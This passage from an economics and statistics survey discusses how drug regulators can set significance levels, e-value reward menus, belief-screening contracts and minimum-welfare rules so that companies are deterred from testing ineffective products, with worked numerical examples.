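Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, bound the share of approved products that are null, using the fact that a company's decision to enter a trial reveals something about its beliefs. With a 5% level, 80% power, a $10 million trial and a $100 million prize, a company enters only if it believes it has at least a 10% chance of passing, which means it thinks its product is at most 93% likely to be null. If companies' beliefs are accurate,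 at most about 47% of approvals are null, because the regulator would approve about 47 null products and 53 working ones out of a thousand at that limit.

In general, write *α* for the level and *p* for the power. If the company cares only about expected profit and the prize is fixed, the share of approvals that are null is at most

*α* × (*pR* − *C*) / ((*p* − *α*) × *C*).

If the regulator doesn't know the power, it can set *p* to 1, which loosens the bound slightly, from 46.7% to 47.4% in this example. At a level of *C*/*R* the bound is 100%, so Tetenov's rule alone doesn't guarantee that any share of approvals will work. To guarantee that no more than 5% of approvals are null in this example, the regulator would need a level of about 0.55%, nearly 20 times stricter than *C*/*R*. No better bound is possible without more information, because the null share equals the bound for some beliefs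 the company could hold.

The actual share of approvals that are null can jump as the level loosens. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the prize is two and a half times the cost. A tenth of companies have products that are 30% likely to be null, and the rest have products that are 80% likely to be null. The better companies enter once the level reaches about 16%. The worse ones enter at about 32%, and the null share of approvals then rises from about 16% to about 58%. A regulator that loosened the level gradually would see little harm until it reached about 32%.

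Most companies are also somewhat averse to risk, and this strengthens the deterrent. Shi and colleagues extend the bound to any company that values each extra dollar less than the one before. In effect, *C* and *R* become the loss and gain in the company's satisfaction rather than in dollars. A standard assumption is that satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth, so that doubling its money is worth the same to a company whatever its size. With the same trial and prize, the bound then depends on how much money the company has:

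| Company's wealth | Lowest chance of approval at which it enters | Largest possible share of null approvals |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 29% | 12% |
| $100 million | 14% | 31% |
| $1 billion | 10.4% | 44% |
| Cares only about expected profit | 10% | 47% |

Risk aversion therefore protects much better against small companies than against large ones, but it also keeps out good products. A company with $20 million and an ordinary product from the running example, which has a 30% chance of working, would have a 27.5% chance of passing, so it wouldn't run the trial. On average, products like this are worth approving after a pass, so the regulator would like them to be tested.

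The bound also falls if null products earn less than working ones after approval. If the prize were $50 million for a null product and $100 million for a working one, the bound for a company that cares only about expected profit would be 37% instead of 47%.

### Several hypotheses in one trial

A company can test one drug on several groups of patients, or for several effects, in the same trial. Statisticians often respond by tightening the significance level for each hypothesis. The best-known method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of hypotheses. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus find that whether a regulator worried about incentives should do this depends on how the cost of the research grows with the number of hypotheses.

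The significance level needed to deter a company from testing products that do not work depends on how the trial's cost grows with the number of hypotheses. Suppose each success earns a separate prize of $100 million. If a trial costs $10 million however many hypotheses it tests, a company with one null hypothesis breaks even at a level of 10%. A company with five gets five chances at a prize for the same cost, so the level for each hypothesis must fall to 2%, which is the Bonferroni correction. If each hypothesis costs $10 million to test, the cost rises in proportion to the possible prizes, and the level can stay at 10%. Most trials probably lie between these extremes. With $5 million in fixed costs and $5 million per hypothesis, testing five hypotheses costs $30 million against $500 million in possible prizes, and the deterrent level is 6%.

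The usual worry, that a company will test many hypotheses and hope that one passes by chance, is justified to the extent that extra hypotheses are cheap to test. Another subgroup analysis of data the company already holds costs almost nothing, but recruiting a new set of patients costs nearly as much as running a new trial.

### The case for looser levels

Some researchers think the conventional level is far too strict for serious diseases, because a dying patient loses much more from a missed cure than from a useless pill. Bates and colleagues report that Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat used a Bayesian decision analysis, which weighs the harm of each kind of error, and in 2019 called for levels from 1% to 30% depending on the class of drug.

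The thousand products can illustrate this argument. Bates and colleagues borrow two ratios from that analysis. For a severe disease, a working drug does ten times as much good as a null drug does harm, and for a mild one, the good is four-sevenths of the harm. If the trial stays the same size and 30% of products work, the best significance level is about 25% for the severe disease and 3.5% for the mild one. For the severe disease, raising the level from 5% to about 25% lets through about 50 more working drugs and about 144 more null ones. Welfare rises from 2,365 to 2,720, on a scale where each approved null drug does 1 unit of harm.

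Bates and colleagues reply that this kind of analysis takes the mix of products as given. With a 25% level, a $50 million trial of a product that does not work breaks even at a prize of about $200 million, compared with $1 billion at a 5% level. They write that companies have "a seemingly infinite supply of abandoned drug candidates", and many of these would become worth testing at the looser level. About 1,400 extra null products would cancel the entire gain in the severe case. That is twice the 700 in the example, so the looser level has some margin, but the supply of abandoned candidates could exceed it.

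The two positions conflict less than they seem to. When the profit from approval is small, even a loose significance level deters companies from testing products that do not work, and Isakov and colleagues' levels may be right. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, puts the deterrent level at about 15% for an average Phase 3 trial. The positions conflict for a drug that treats a severe disease and sells at a very high price, because weighing harms against benefits favors a loose level, while deterring ineffective products requires a strict one.

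### A regulator that does not know the cost or the prize

Tetenov's model assumes that the regulator knows *C* and *R*, but in practice it mostly doesn't. Tetenov also lacks data for individual drugs and uses averages instead. A Phase 3 programme cost $119.2 million on average, in present value. Tetenov puts the average prize at $802 million, arguing that profits from approved drugs roughly match the research spending behind them. These averages give a *C*/*R* of 14.9%. For drugs in the top tenth, whose sales are about 5.5 times the average, the ratio is 2.7%.

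A regulator that set one level of 14.9% for everyone would therefore fail to deter null products with above-average prizes. A level of 2.7% would deter nearly all null products, but also some good ones with small markets. Uncertainty about costs is as serious a problem. Bates and colleagues collect estimates of Phase 3 costs that range from a median of $20 million to a mean of $291 million. For a drug with a $1 billion prize, *C*/*R* ranges from 2% to 29% across these estimates.

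The average is also the wrong cost to use, because a company with a null product wants the cheapest trial allowed. The regulator can require a minimum trial size, which puts a floor under *C*. If it also has a ceiling for *R*, it can divide the floor by the ceiling to get a level that deters every null product, without knowing the true figures for any of them. But with a floor of $50 million and a ceiling of $80 billion, the level is 0.0625%, the same as in the old two-trial rule. For a drug with a prize of $500 million, *C*/*R* is 10%, so this level would be 160 times stricter than deterrence requires.

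The relevant prize is what a null product would earn if approved, which may be well below the sales of a successful drug. Insurers may refuse to pay much for a drug with marginal evidence, patients may sue, and the company's reputation may suffer. Hossain and colleagues argue that an ineffective drug would rarely become a blockbuster because its failure would show up after approval. If so, regulators could deter null products with a looser significance level than sales figures suggest. But the gap in earnings is hard to measure because regulators try to keep ineffective drugs off the market.

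If the significance level varies with each company's own costs, a company could get a looser test by spending more on its trial. Taken literally, the rule sets a level of 10% for a $10 million trial with a $100 million prize, and 50% for a $50 million trial with the same prize. Tetenov leaves open whether a regulator should accept every design on these terms or discourage some of them.

Regulators can also change the cost of trials and the reward for approval without changing the significance level. The Orphan Drug Act, a US law, lowers the cost and raises the reward for drugs that treat rare diseases. This makes it worthwhile for companies to test good drugs for small markets at the conventional level, but it also reduces the loss that deters them from testing drugs that do not work. Bates and colleagues instead offer companies a menu of rewards tied to the evidence, which does not require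 the regulator to know *R*.

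## Can a menu of rewards tied to the evidence do better than one pass mark?

To use Tetenov's rule, a regulator has to know what approval is worth to each company, which companies have good reasons not to reveal. Bates and colleagues avoid the problem by letting each company choose its own test. They replace the fixed reward for passing with a licence to earn profits up to a limit that depends on how strong the trial's evidence is.

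Their statistical contract works as follows:

1. The regulator publishes a menu of reward functions. Each function lists, for every possible trial result, the most profit the company may earn.
2. The company picks one function or walks away.
3. The company pays *C* to run the trial.
4. The trial produces a result, and the company gets a licence to earn up to the amount that its function lists for that result.

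The company knows whether its product works, but the regulator doesn't and has no estimate of how many companies hold null products. Bates and colleagues call the contract incentive-aligned if a company with a null product can't expect to earn more than *C*, whichever function it picks.

### E-values

An e-value is a score for a trial result. It is never negative, and it averages at most 1 when the product is null. Suppose a trial can end in three ways:

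| Result | Chance for a null product | Chance for a working product | E-value | Licence for a $10 million trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 80% | 20% | 0.25 | $2.5 million |
| Good | 15% | 30% | 2 | $20 million |
| Excellent | 5% | 50% | 10 | $100 million |

Each score in the table is a likelihood ratio, the chance of the result for a working product divided by its chance for a null one. On average, a null product scores 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 1 and a working product scores 5.65.

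A score of 20 for an excellent result and zero for anything else also qualifies, because it averages 1 for a null product. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, call this an all-or-nothing e-value. Any ordinary test can be written this way, with a score of 1 divided by the significance level for a pass and zero for a fail. A regulator can also turn any score that qualifies into a valid 5% test by approving only products that score 20 or more. A null product can score that high at most 5% of the time, because otherwise its average would exceed 1.

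The more familiar measure of evidence is the p-value, the chance that a null product would do at least as well as the product did in the trial. Ramdas and Wang explain that an e-value of 25 is stronger evidence than a p-value of 0.04, even though 1/25 is 0.04. A regulator can choose a level of 5% or 4% after seeing an e-value of 25, but with a p-value it has to choose the level before it sees the data.

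A menu deters null products exactly when every reward function on it, divided by the trial's cost *C*, is an e-value. Suppose a reward function gives a licence *f* that depends on the trial's result. A company with a null product can't expect a profit if and only if the average of *f* is at most *C*, or equivalently the average of *f*/*C* is at most 1. Since a licence is never negative, this is the same as *f*/*C* being an e-value. Under a fixed 5% test with a prize of *R*, *f*/*C* is *R*/*C* for a pass, and its average for a null product is 0.05 × *R*/*C*. This is at most 1 only if the prize is no more than 20 times the cost, which is Tetenov's condition again.

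### What can the regulator guarantee?

Bates and colleagues prove that a menu is maximin optimal, meaning that no other menu has a better worst case, if and only if it is incentive-aligned. As with Tetenov's rule, the argument is that an incentive-aligned menu's welfare can't fall below zero, because only working products enter, while any other menu's welfare turns negative when nearly all products are null. The proof assumes that a company stays out if it would exactly break even.

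A menu on which every licence is zero is also maximin optimal, so this theorem doesn't determine which menu the regulator should offer. Bates and colleagues compare the incentive-aligned menus and prove that the largest, which contains every e-value multiplied by *C*, is best if the welfare from a working product rises linearly with the size of its licence. Only companies with working products enter, and each picks the function with the highest expected licence. Under that condition, the company's choice is also best for society, so adding options can't reduce welfare.

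The straight-line assumption is plausible if a bigger licence means more patients treated, but less so if it means a higher price, or if the patients who need a drug most get it first. Then half a licence does more than half the good, and society would prefer a safer reward function than the one the company picks. Even without the assumption, the largest menu attracts the most working products and gives them the largest expected licences.

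The largest menu is infinite, but the regulator doesn't have to list every option. The company proposes a reward function, and the regulator checks that a null product's average licence would be at most *C*.

A menu that keeps out every bad product may also deter some good ones. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) work out when a regulator can avoid this, for companies that sell access to AI models the regulator can only test from outside. A provider pays an entry fee and receives a licence that depends on its test results. The regulator can keep out every non-compliant provider and attract every compliant one only if any random mixture of non-compliant models also counts as non-compliant (technically, the set of non-compliant models must also be closed). Suppose a rule requires 70% accuracy for each of two groups of users. One model scores 95% and 55%,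 another scores 55% and 95%, and a provider that picks between them with equal probability scores 75% for both. The mixture complies, but its expected licence is the average of the two models' licences, so no menu that deters both models can attract it. Singh and colleagues suggest regulating a weighted average of the groups' accuracy instead. They also tested a licence on an image benchmark where the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird. With a fee of 15 and a licence cap of 250, a model trained to do well on the hardest group reached the cap, while a standard model never recovered the fee.

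### Which reward does the company choose?

In the three-result example, the regulator's condition limits a null product's average licence to $10 million, and a company with a working product can treat that limit as a budget. Each dollar of licence for an excellent result uses 5 cents of the budget, because 5% of null products do that well, and brings a working product 50 cents on average. A dollar for a good result uses 15 cents and brings 30, and a dollar for a poor result uses 80 cents and brings 20. The company should therefore put as much as it can on excellent results first, then on good ones.

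The size of the market limits how large a licence the company can usefully attach to each result. If the drug could earn at most $50 million, a $50 million licence for an excellent result uses $2.5 million of the budget, and the same licence for a good result uses the remaining $7.5 million. The company has in effect chosen a test that 20% of null products pass, and it expects to earn 80% of $50 million, or $40 million, compared with $31.5 million from the graded licences in the table. If the drug could earn $200 million, a $200 million licence for an excellent result uses the whole budget, and the company has in effect chosen a test that 5% of null products pass.

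The general version of this argument is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about hypothesis tests. Among all tests with the same significance level, the most powerful one passes the results with the highest likelihood ratios. Bates and colleagues divide the licence by the market's value *R* to get a number between 0 and 1 that acts as a chance of approval. The company wants to maximise the average chance for its own product, but the average for a null product can be at most *C*/*R*. Its best licence is therefore worth *R* for results above a cut-off and nothing for results below it, with the cut-off set to give a significance level of *C*/*R*.

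So each company picks the level that Tetenov's rule would have set for it, without the regulator having to learn *R*. The regulator also does not need to know how large an effect to look for, because the company chooses the test that best suits what it knows about its drug.

The regulator still needs to know the trial's cost, *C*. If it believes that a $10 million trial cost $20 million, it will allow licences worth an average of $20 million for a useless drug, and the company will make an average profit of $10 million. Companies can exaggerate their costs, so the menu solves only half of the regulator's information problem.

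The all-or-nothing choice also depends on the company caring only about expected profit. If each doubling of the licence were worth the same to the company (logarithmic utility), it would choose the graded licences in the table, because the likelihood ratio maximises the expected logarithm of an e-value. Companies with null products would still stay out, because risk aversion strengthens the deterrent, as it does under a single test.

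### Prizes of five and fifty times the cost

The table compares a fixed 5% test with the menu for the ordinary trial in the running example, where 300 products work, 700 are null, and owners know which kind they have. It covers prizes of five and fifty times the trial's cost.

| Prize | Rule | Significance level | Working products approved | Null products approved | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
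| 5*C* | Fixed test | 5% | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| 5*C* | Menu | 20% | 285 | 0 | 285 |
| 50*C* | Fixed test | 5% | 240 | 35 | 205 |
| 50*C* | Menu | 2% | 200 | 0 | 200 |

With the smaller prize, null products stay out under both rules. The fixed test is stricter than it needs to be, so the menu approves 45 more working products while still keeping null products out. With the larger prize, owners of null products expect a profit of 1.5*C* each under the fixed test, so they all enter. The menu keeps them out, but its stricter level means it approves 40 fewer working products, and welfare is slightly lower than under the fixed test.

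Bates and colleagues make a similar comparison for a much weaker trial, in which a working product's result averages only one standard deviation better than a null product's. They use the benefit-to-harm ratios given earlier for severe and mild diseases. When the prize is 5*C*, the menu does better for any mix that includes some working products, because its looser level raises power from about 26% to 56%. When the prize is 50*C*, the menu's level is 2% and its power only about 15%. Under these assumptions, it does better than the fixed test only if more than about 96% of products are null for a severe disease, or more than about 56% for a mild one.

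These numbers partly support the objection that a regulator shouldn't plan for the worst case. For a severe disease, the fixed test would be slightly better than the menu even with 20 null drugs for every effective one, the ratio in Bates and colleagues' opening illustration. If a regulator had good reason to think null drugs were scarcer than that, it would approve too few drugs by following the menu.

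Bates and colleagues answered the case for looser levels by arguing that a rule that makes null products profitable attracts more of them, and the same reply applies here. In the running example, the menu produces more welfare than the fixed test once there are more than about 800 null products, only 100 more than the example starts with. As more null products enter, welfare keeps falling under the fixed test but stays at 200 under the menu.

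The menu's disadvantage also shrinks if companies can enlarge their trials. Reaching 95% power at a 5% level takes about 1.75 times as many participants as the ordinary trial, and at a 2% level it takes about 2.2 times as many. The difference costs less than half of *C*, which is trivial for a company with a prize of 50*C*. If companies with working products ran these larger trials under both rules, welfare would be 285 under the menu and 250 under the fixed test.

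### Companies that only have a guess

The contract assumes that a company knows whether its drug works. For companies that don't, Bates and colleagues defend incentive alignment as a minimum requirement, since a rule that makes it profitable to test a drug known not to work will also attract trials of doubtful drugs. But this requirement isn't enough, because a company that is almost sure its drug doesn't work can still profit from a trial at a significance level of *C*/*R*.

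The same four researchers addressed this problem in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023). They assume the company acts on its own prior, which the regulator can't see but can partly infer from how much the company is willing to spend. Shi and colleagues used the same kind of inference to derive their limit on the share of null approvals.

Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025), in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, go further and design menus that lead companies to reveal their beliefs. Each contract on the menu combines a significance level *α*, a reward *R* for approval and an entry cost *C*. If a company thinks its product is null with probability *q*, and the test has power *p*, its expected profit is

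*R* × (*qα* + (1 − *q*)*p*) − *C*.

For each contract, profit falls in a straight line as *q* rises. The larger the gap between a working product's chance of approval and a null product's, the steeper the line. Confident companies (low *q*) prefer steep lines and doubtful ones prefer flat lines, so a regulator that prices the contracts correctly can get each company to pick the one meant for it.

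Suppose every approval is worth $100 million and the trial is the ordinary one. Half the companies think their product has a 70% chance of working, and half think 20%. The regulator wants at most 10% of the approvals in each group to be null. If it could see the companies' beliefs, it would test the confident ones at about 25% and the doubtful ones at about 1.8%. It can't, so it offers both tests at different prices:

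| Contract | Entry cost | Expected profit, confident company | Expected profit, doubtful company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% level | $14.5 million | $31.7 million | $0 |
| 25% level | $41 million | $34.1 million | −$1.7 million |

The looser test raises a confident company's expected reward by $28.8 million and a doubtful company's by $24.8 million. If the regulator sets the surcharge for the looser test between those two amounts, only confident companies will choose it. Per thousand products, the menu approves about 403 that work, compared with about 386 under the best single test with the same 10% share of null approvals.

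Shi and colleagues prove that every menu that sorts companies this way corresponds to a convex curve of a company's expected profit as a function of *q*. If the regulator can set the rewards as well as the costs, it can make the extra profit it has to leave with companies as small as it likes. But the market usually sets the reward for a drug, which limits how loose the tests can be. Beyond a certain level, about 11% for the ordinary trial, loosening a test raises a null product's chance of approval by more than a working product's, and the looser contract starts to appeal to the wrong companies. The 25% contract above works only because no company's belief falls between those of the two groups.

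Shi and colleagues suggest that when the reward is fixed, the FDA could vary the entry cost by requiring extra trial work or a down payment. A regulator that sold looser tests would be open to political attack, and a small company with a good drug might not have $41 million to put down. The calculation also assumes that the regulator knows the test's power, which depends on how well the drug works.

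### Honest claims about the size of the effect

A regulator may also want a company to say, before the trial, how large an effect it expects. The likelihood-ratio licence gives the company a reason to exaggerate. Ramdas (2026), in *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, considers a product whose results follow a bell curve with an average effect of *μ* and a standard deviation of *σ*. If the company claims an effect of *m*, the licence pays exp(*mμ*/*σ*²) times the cost on average, which increases with *m* whenever *μ* is positive. If the true effect is half a standard deviation, an honest claim earns 1.28 times the cost on average, and a claim of two standard deviations earns 2.72 times.

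The standard deviation is a nuisance parameter that affects what the company earns but not whether the product works. If the regulator accepts the company's word on it, deterrence also fails. A company with a null product and a true standard deviation of 1 could claim a standard deviation of 0.8 and an effect of 1, and earn on average about 1.55 times the cost of the trial.

Ramdas designs a licence that avoids both problems. The company gets its cost back, plus a bonus that is largest when the result equals its claim, minus an amount of the same shape that is largest when the result is zero. Noise scatters results evenly on both sides of the true effect, so the company maximizes its expected bonus by claiming the true effect, and it doesn't need to know how noisy the trial is. A product with no effect loses money on average.

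This licence always pays less than twice the cost, and often much less. If the effect, the noise and the width of the bonus are equal, the company's expected profit is at most 16% of the cost. Ramdas therefore mixes the licence with a reward that grows with the evidence and doesn't depend on the claim. That reward alone would pay 186 times the cost if all ten results in a trial were positive.

Ramdas also proves that some assumption about rare, severe outcomes is unavoidable. A harmful drug could be identical to a good one except that one patient in a million suffers a harm so large that it cancels the average benefit. A trial of a thousand people would almost never tell them apart. Any licence that made the good drug profitable would make the harmful one profitable too, so no menu can deter every harmful drug of this kind and still reward any good one. The problem goes away if there is a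 known limit on how bad an outcome can be, as there is for survival time, which can't be less than zero. Two independent observations are then enough to get honest claims about the average effect, even if nobody knows how the outcomes are distributed.

These results hold for a company that cares only about expected profit, makes its claim before the trial, can't falsify data and doesn't choose when to stop.

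### What if the regulator can't cap profits?

The FDA doesn't limit drug prices or profits, so it couldn't issue these licences under its current powers. Bates and colleagues reply that the cap would rarely affect a company whose drug works, because its costs rise in proportion to the number of participants while its e-value grows exponentially. At the average effect in their simulation, a fifth of a standard deviation, a working product's typical likelihood ratio is about 7 after 100 participants, 55 after 200 and 3,000 after 400. A trial that compares two equal groups would need about four times as many people. A company with a good drug could therefore run a trial large enough to earn a licence for its whole market.

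The regulator must still be able to enforce the cap, even if it never costs an honest company anything. Without enforcement, a company with a $10 million trial could propose a reward function for a $50 million market and get a test that a null product would pass 20% of the time. If the true market were $500 million, a null product would earn $100 million on average.

Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, suggest that the reward could be the scope of the market authorisation instead of a sum of money. A drug regulator already decides which patients a drug is for, so it could allow wider use after stronger evidence. But the regulator would then have to work out how much each group of patients is worth to the company, so it would again need to know the size of the market. Chugg and colleagues also extend the contract to trials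 in which evidence accumulates over time.

A regulator can also offer different rules for different trials without using money. Min (2023), in *Screening for experiments*, studies a regulator that can only approve or reject. Neither side knows whether the product works, but only the company knows which trials it can run. Hossain and colleagues describe this as a model of firms of different sizes choosing between cheaper and more expensive trials. The regulator commits in advance to a decision for each combination of trial and result.

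Suppose small firms can afford only a quick test, which 95% of working products and 20% of null ones pass. Large firms can also afford a thorough trial, which 99% of working products and 1% of null ones pass. With the usual 30% of products working, a product has a 42.5% chance of passing the quick test and a 30.4% chance of passing the thorough trial, so even a large firm that didn't care about the cost would choose the quick test. After a pass, the regulator would want to approve the product, as with the looser 20% test in the opening section.

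Min's regulator must choose between better trials and better decisions after the trials. In this example, it could commit to rejecting three in ten of the products that pass the quick test. That cuts the chance of approval to just below 30%, and large firms would switch to the thorough trial if they ignored its cost. With a thousand products from each kind of firm, welfare rises from 290 to about 392, even though the regulator rejects some small firms' products that it would rather approve. If small firms owned more than about three-quarters of the products, the regulator would do better to approve everything that passes and accept weaker evidence from the large firms. Min finds that either approach can be optimal, depending on which trials each type of firm can run.

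## How would a minimum on expected welfare work?

With a menu of rewards, the regulator doesn't have to know what approval is worth, but it still has to know what the trial costs. In May 2026, Adusumilli and Vemulapati proposed a rule that requires neither. The regulator announces a minimum level of expected social welfare and commits to allowing every trial design that reaches it. The company picks the qualifying design it likes best, pays for the trial and runs it as planned. The regulator then approves the product if the estimated effect is zero or greater.

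The regulator calculates expected welfare before the first patient enrols. It uses the prior and the company's protocol to work out how often the trial would lead to approval and how much the approved products would help patients on average. For a complicated protocol, it could simulate the trial many times, each time drawing an effect from the prior, applying the protocol to imaginary patients, and recording the effect if the product is approved and zero if it isn't. The average of the recorded values estimates expected welfare. The calculation excludes the company's costs and profits.

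The minimum doesn't depend on the company's costs, so the company gains nothing by overstating them. The costs still affect the trial, because the company knows them and uses them to choose the design. A company that pays little per participant will submit a different protocol from one that pays a lot, but both protocols will provide the minimum expected welfare.

### The running example with a minimum of 205

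Suppose the regulator sets the minimum at 205 per thousand products, which is the welfare from the ordinary 5% trial. Adusumilli and Vemulapati recommend this kind of benchmark, the welfare that a conventional trial would produce under the same prior. If we ignore the cost of participants, the company wants as many approvals as possible. It starts by passing all 300 working products, which raise both approvals and welfare. Welfare is then 300, which is 95 above the minimum, so the company also passes null products until welfare falls to 205.

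| Rule | Working products approved | Null products approved | All approvals | Null share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 5% trial | 240 | 35 | 275 | 13% |
| Minimum of 0 | 300 | 300 | 600 | 50% |
| Minimum of 100 | 300 | 200 | 500 | 40% |
| Minimum of 205 | 300 | 95 | 395 | 24% |
| Minimum of 250 | 300 | 50 | 350 | 14% |
| Minimum of 300 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 0% |

With a minimum of zero, the company runs its unrestricted persuasion trial, and each point added to the minimum reduces null approvals by one. At a minimum of 205, welfare is the same as under the ordinary trial, but 24% of approvals are null instead of 13%. The regulator also approves every working product, so 60 more of them reach patients than under the ordinary trial, along with 60 more null products.

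Whether that is a fair exchange depends on how accurately the regulator has measured harm. If an approved null product really does 1.5 units of harm instead of 1, the ordinary trial yields 187.5 and the company's design only 157.5. A design that a company has pushed right down to the minimum leaves little slack for mistakes of this kind. (If the true harm is 0.5, the company's design is the better one, at 252.5 against 222.5.)

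The minimum also applies to the average, not to each approval. In the design above, every product that passes has a 76% chance of working. But the company could instead offer a trial that proves 205 products work and leaves another 190 with exactly a 50% chance of working. The totals are the same, so this design also meets the minimum.

The number of participants matters because no finite trial detects every working product. The next table assumes a sequential trial, which ends as soon as the regulator's belief reaches an upper or a lower level. The average trial sizes come from Abraham Wald's standard formulas for such trials. Every row has welfare of 205.

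| Working products approved | Null products approved | Belief at which the trial ends in approval | Belief at which it ends in rejection | Average participants (ordinary trial = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 35 | 87% | 8% | 49 |
| 285 | 80 | 78% | 2% | 70 |
| 297 | 92 | 76% | 0.5% | 101 |
| 299.7 | 94.7 | 76% | 0.05% | 146 |

In each successive row of the table, the company approves on slightly weaker evidence and takes much longer to give up. Going from the second row to the third brings 24 more approvals per thousand products and costs as much as 305 ordinary trials, so it makes sense only if an approval is worth at least about 13 ordinary trials. Going on to the fourth row makes sense only if an approval is worth more than 80. A company with a $10 million trial would go that far if approval were worth $1 billion, but would stop near the second row if it were worth $100 million.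 The regulator doesn't need to know which case applies.

### What the regulator has to know instead

The calculation depends on the prior, so a company can gain by making its product look more promising. Suppose it persuades the regulator that 40% of products like its own work, when only 30% do. A trial that passes every working product and 32.5% of null ones would then appear to deliver expected welfare of 205 but would actually deliver about 72. The ordinary 5% trial would still have delivered 205, because its pass mark doesn't depend on the prior. A minimum on expected welfare therefore avoids the problem of hidden costs but makes the regulator rely on a prior that can be disputed. That is worthwhile where past trials can be used to estimate the prior well, and doubtful for the first drug of its kind.

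Deterrence is also weaker. If owners know whether their products work, deterrence depends on a null product's chance of approval, which has risen from 5% to 13.6% (95 in 700). For a $10 million trial, the prize at which testing a null product breaks even falls from $200 million to about $74 million. About 1,500 extra null products would cancel out the 205, compared with 4,100 under the ordinary trial.

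Adusumilli and Vemulapati reply that the prior and the minimum together screen out bad candidates indirectly. They do, but by excluding whole classes of products. If only 20% of the products in a class work, even a perfect trial yields expected welfare of 200 per thousand products, so no design for that class can reach a minimum of 205. A regulator that finds this too harsh can tie the minimum to the prior, as the conventional-trial benchmark does, but this weakens the protection for classes with few working products, which need it most. For a class in which 5% of products work, a conventional trial of the ordinary size yields about 19 per thousand, even if the regulator uses all the data. A company held to a minimum of 19 could get all 50 working products and 31 null ones approved.

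The regulator also has to decide how high to set the minimum. Adusumilli and Vemulapati treat it as given and say it determines how the regulator and the company split the gains from the trial. Raising it gives patients more, until companies with small markets decide no qualifying trial is worth paying for. In the running example, the cheapest sequential trial that delivers 285 needs about two and a half times as many participants as the cheapest one that delivers 205. Without knowing costs and profits, the regulator can't tell in advance which companies a given minimum would drive out.

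### Hidden costs when the regulator can pay

The regulator can't tailor its terms to a company's true costs. *Designing Incentives for Heterogeneous Researchers* (Yoder, 2022) has the same restriction, but its principal pays for the research and so can use money to sort researchers by cost.

Suppose a government wants trials from two companies. The efficient one can run a small trial for $10 million or a large one for $20 million. The inefficient one needs $15 million or $30 million, and the government doesn't know which company is which. If it offers $30 million for a large trial, both accept, and the efficient company makes a profit of $10 million. The government could instead let each company choose between $15 million for a small trial and $25 million for a large one. The inefficient company then takes the small trial and breaks even. The efficient company makes $5 million either way,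 so it is willing to run the large one. The government pays $40 million in total instead of $60 million, but it gets a worse trial from the inefficient company.

Yoder proves that this pattern holds generally when the question has two possible answers, such as whether a drug works. Researchers with lower costs run more informative experiments. The lowest-cost researcher runs the experiment that the principal would have ordered if it had known the costs, while all the others run less informative ones. Here, "less informative" means that nobody would be better off relying on the results of that experiment, whatever their aims. Wang (2025), in *Contracting with heterogeneous researchers*, extends the model to questions with more than two answers. In that case, better researchers still run more expensive experiments, but these aren't always more informative.

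One of Yoder's results bears on trials that can stop early. If such a trial ends quickly on strong evidence, an outsider can't see how long the company would have persisted with weak evidence, so a payment can't easily depend on the full design. He shows that, in the two-answer case, the principal loses nothing by paying only for how far the result moves its belief. (The US government's 2020 contracts with the vaccine makers Moderna and Novavax did specify the trial designs. They covered the companies' observable costs and added a fixed fee, and Moderna initially resisted parts of the government's design that it considered too burdensome.)

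A drug regulator usually has no research budget, and the companies that come to it are already willing to pay for trials. A single minimum on expected welfare suits such a regulator, but it doesn't sort efficient companies from inefficient ones. An efficient company has to deliver no more expected welfare than an inefficient one, and it keeps whatever it saves.

### The full model

Each of the thousand products either works or doesn't, but in Adusumilli and Vemulapati's full model a product's effect can take any value. Patients' outcomes average *μ*₁ in the new-treatment arm and *μ*₀ in the old-treatment arm, with standard deviations *σ*₁ and *σ*₀. The regulator and the experimenter both know the standard deviations but not the averages, and they share a Gaussian (bell-curve) prior for each average.

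Evidence arrives as a continuous stream. The running total of outcomes in each arm drifts at a rate equal to the arm's true average, plus random noise. Each unit of evidence costs the company the same amount, *c*. The model leaves out the fixed cost of setting up a trial because it doesn't affect which design is best, although it can affect whether a company runs a trial.

Let *m* be the current estimate of the effect *μ*₁ − *μ*₀, combining the prior and the data. The company chooses how to split participants and when to stop to maximise its expected private benefit, *B* × Pr(approval), minus the expected cost of participants. Its choices must keep the expected welfare from the regulator's decision, which is the expected value of max(*m*, 0), at or above the minimum *V*₀.

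Problems with a side condition are awkward to solve step by step, because what the company should do now depends on what it would have done on every other path the trial could have taken. The way out is to put a price *λ* on welfare and drop the condition. The company then acts as if it were a single decision-maker maximising

*B* × Pr(approval) + *λ* × (expected welfare) − *c* × (expected number of participants).

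The trial falls short of the minimum if the price *λ* is too low, overshoots it if the price is too high, and meets it exactly at the right price. In the running example with free participants, the right price is the value of one approval, because one extra point of welfare means one fewer null product approved for the company. If the company's preferred trial already meets the minimum, *λ* is zero and the minimum has no effect.

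This replacement isn't always valid, but Adusumilli and Vemulapati prove that it is here, because the company may randomise. If one stopping rule gives the company a high payoff and patients a low one, and another does the reverse, tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives each side the average of its two payoffs. The set of achievable outcomes is therefore convex, so some price will lead to the best point on its edge.

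### Why both sides want the same split

Both sides want the split that measures the effect most cheaply. To find it, suppose that *n*₁ people get the new treatment and *n*₀ the old one. The variance of the estimated difference is

*σ*₁²/*n*₁ + *σ*₀²/*n*₀,

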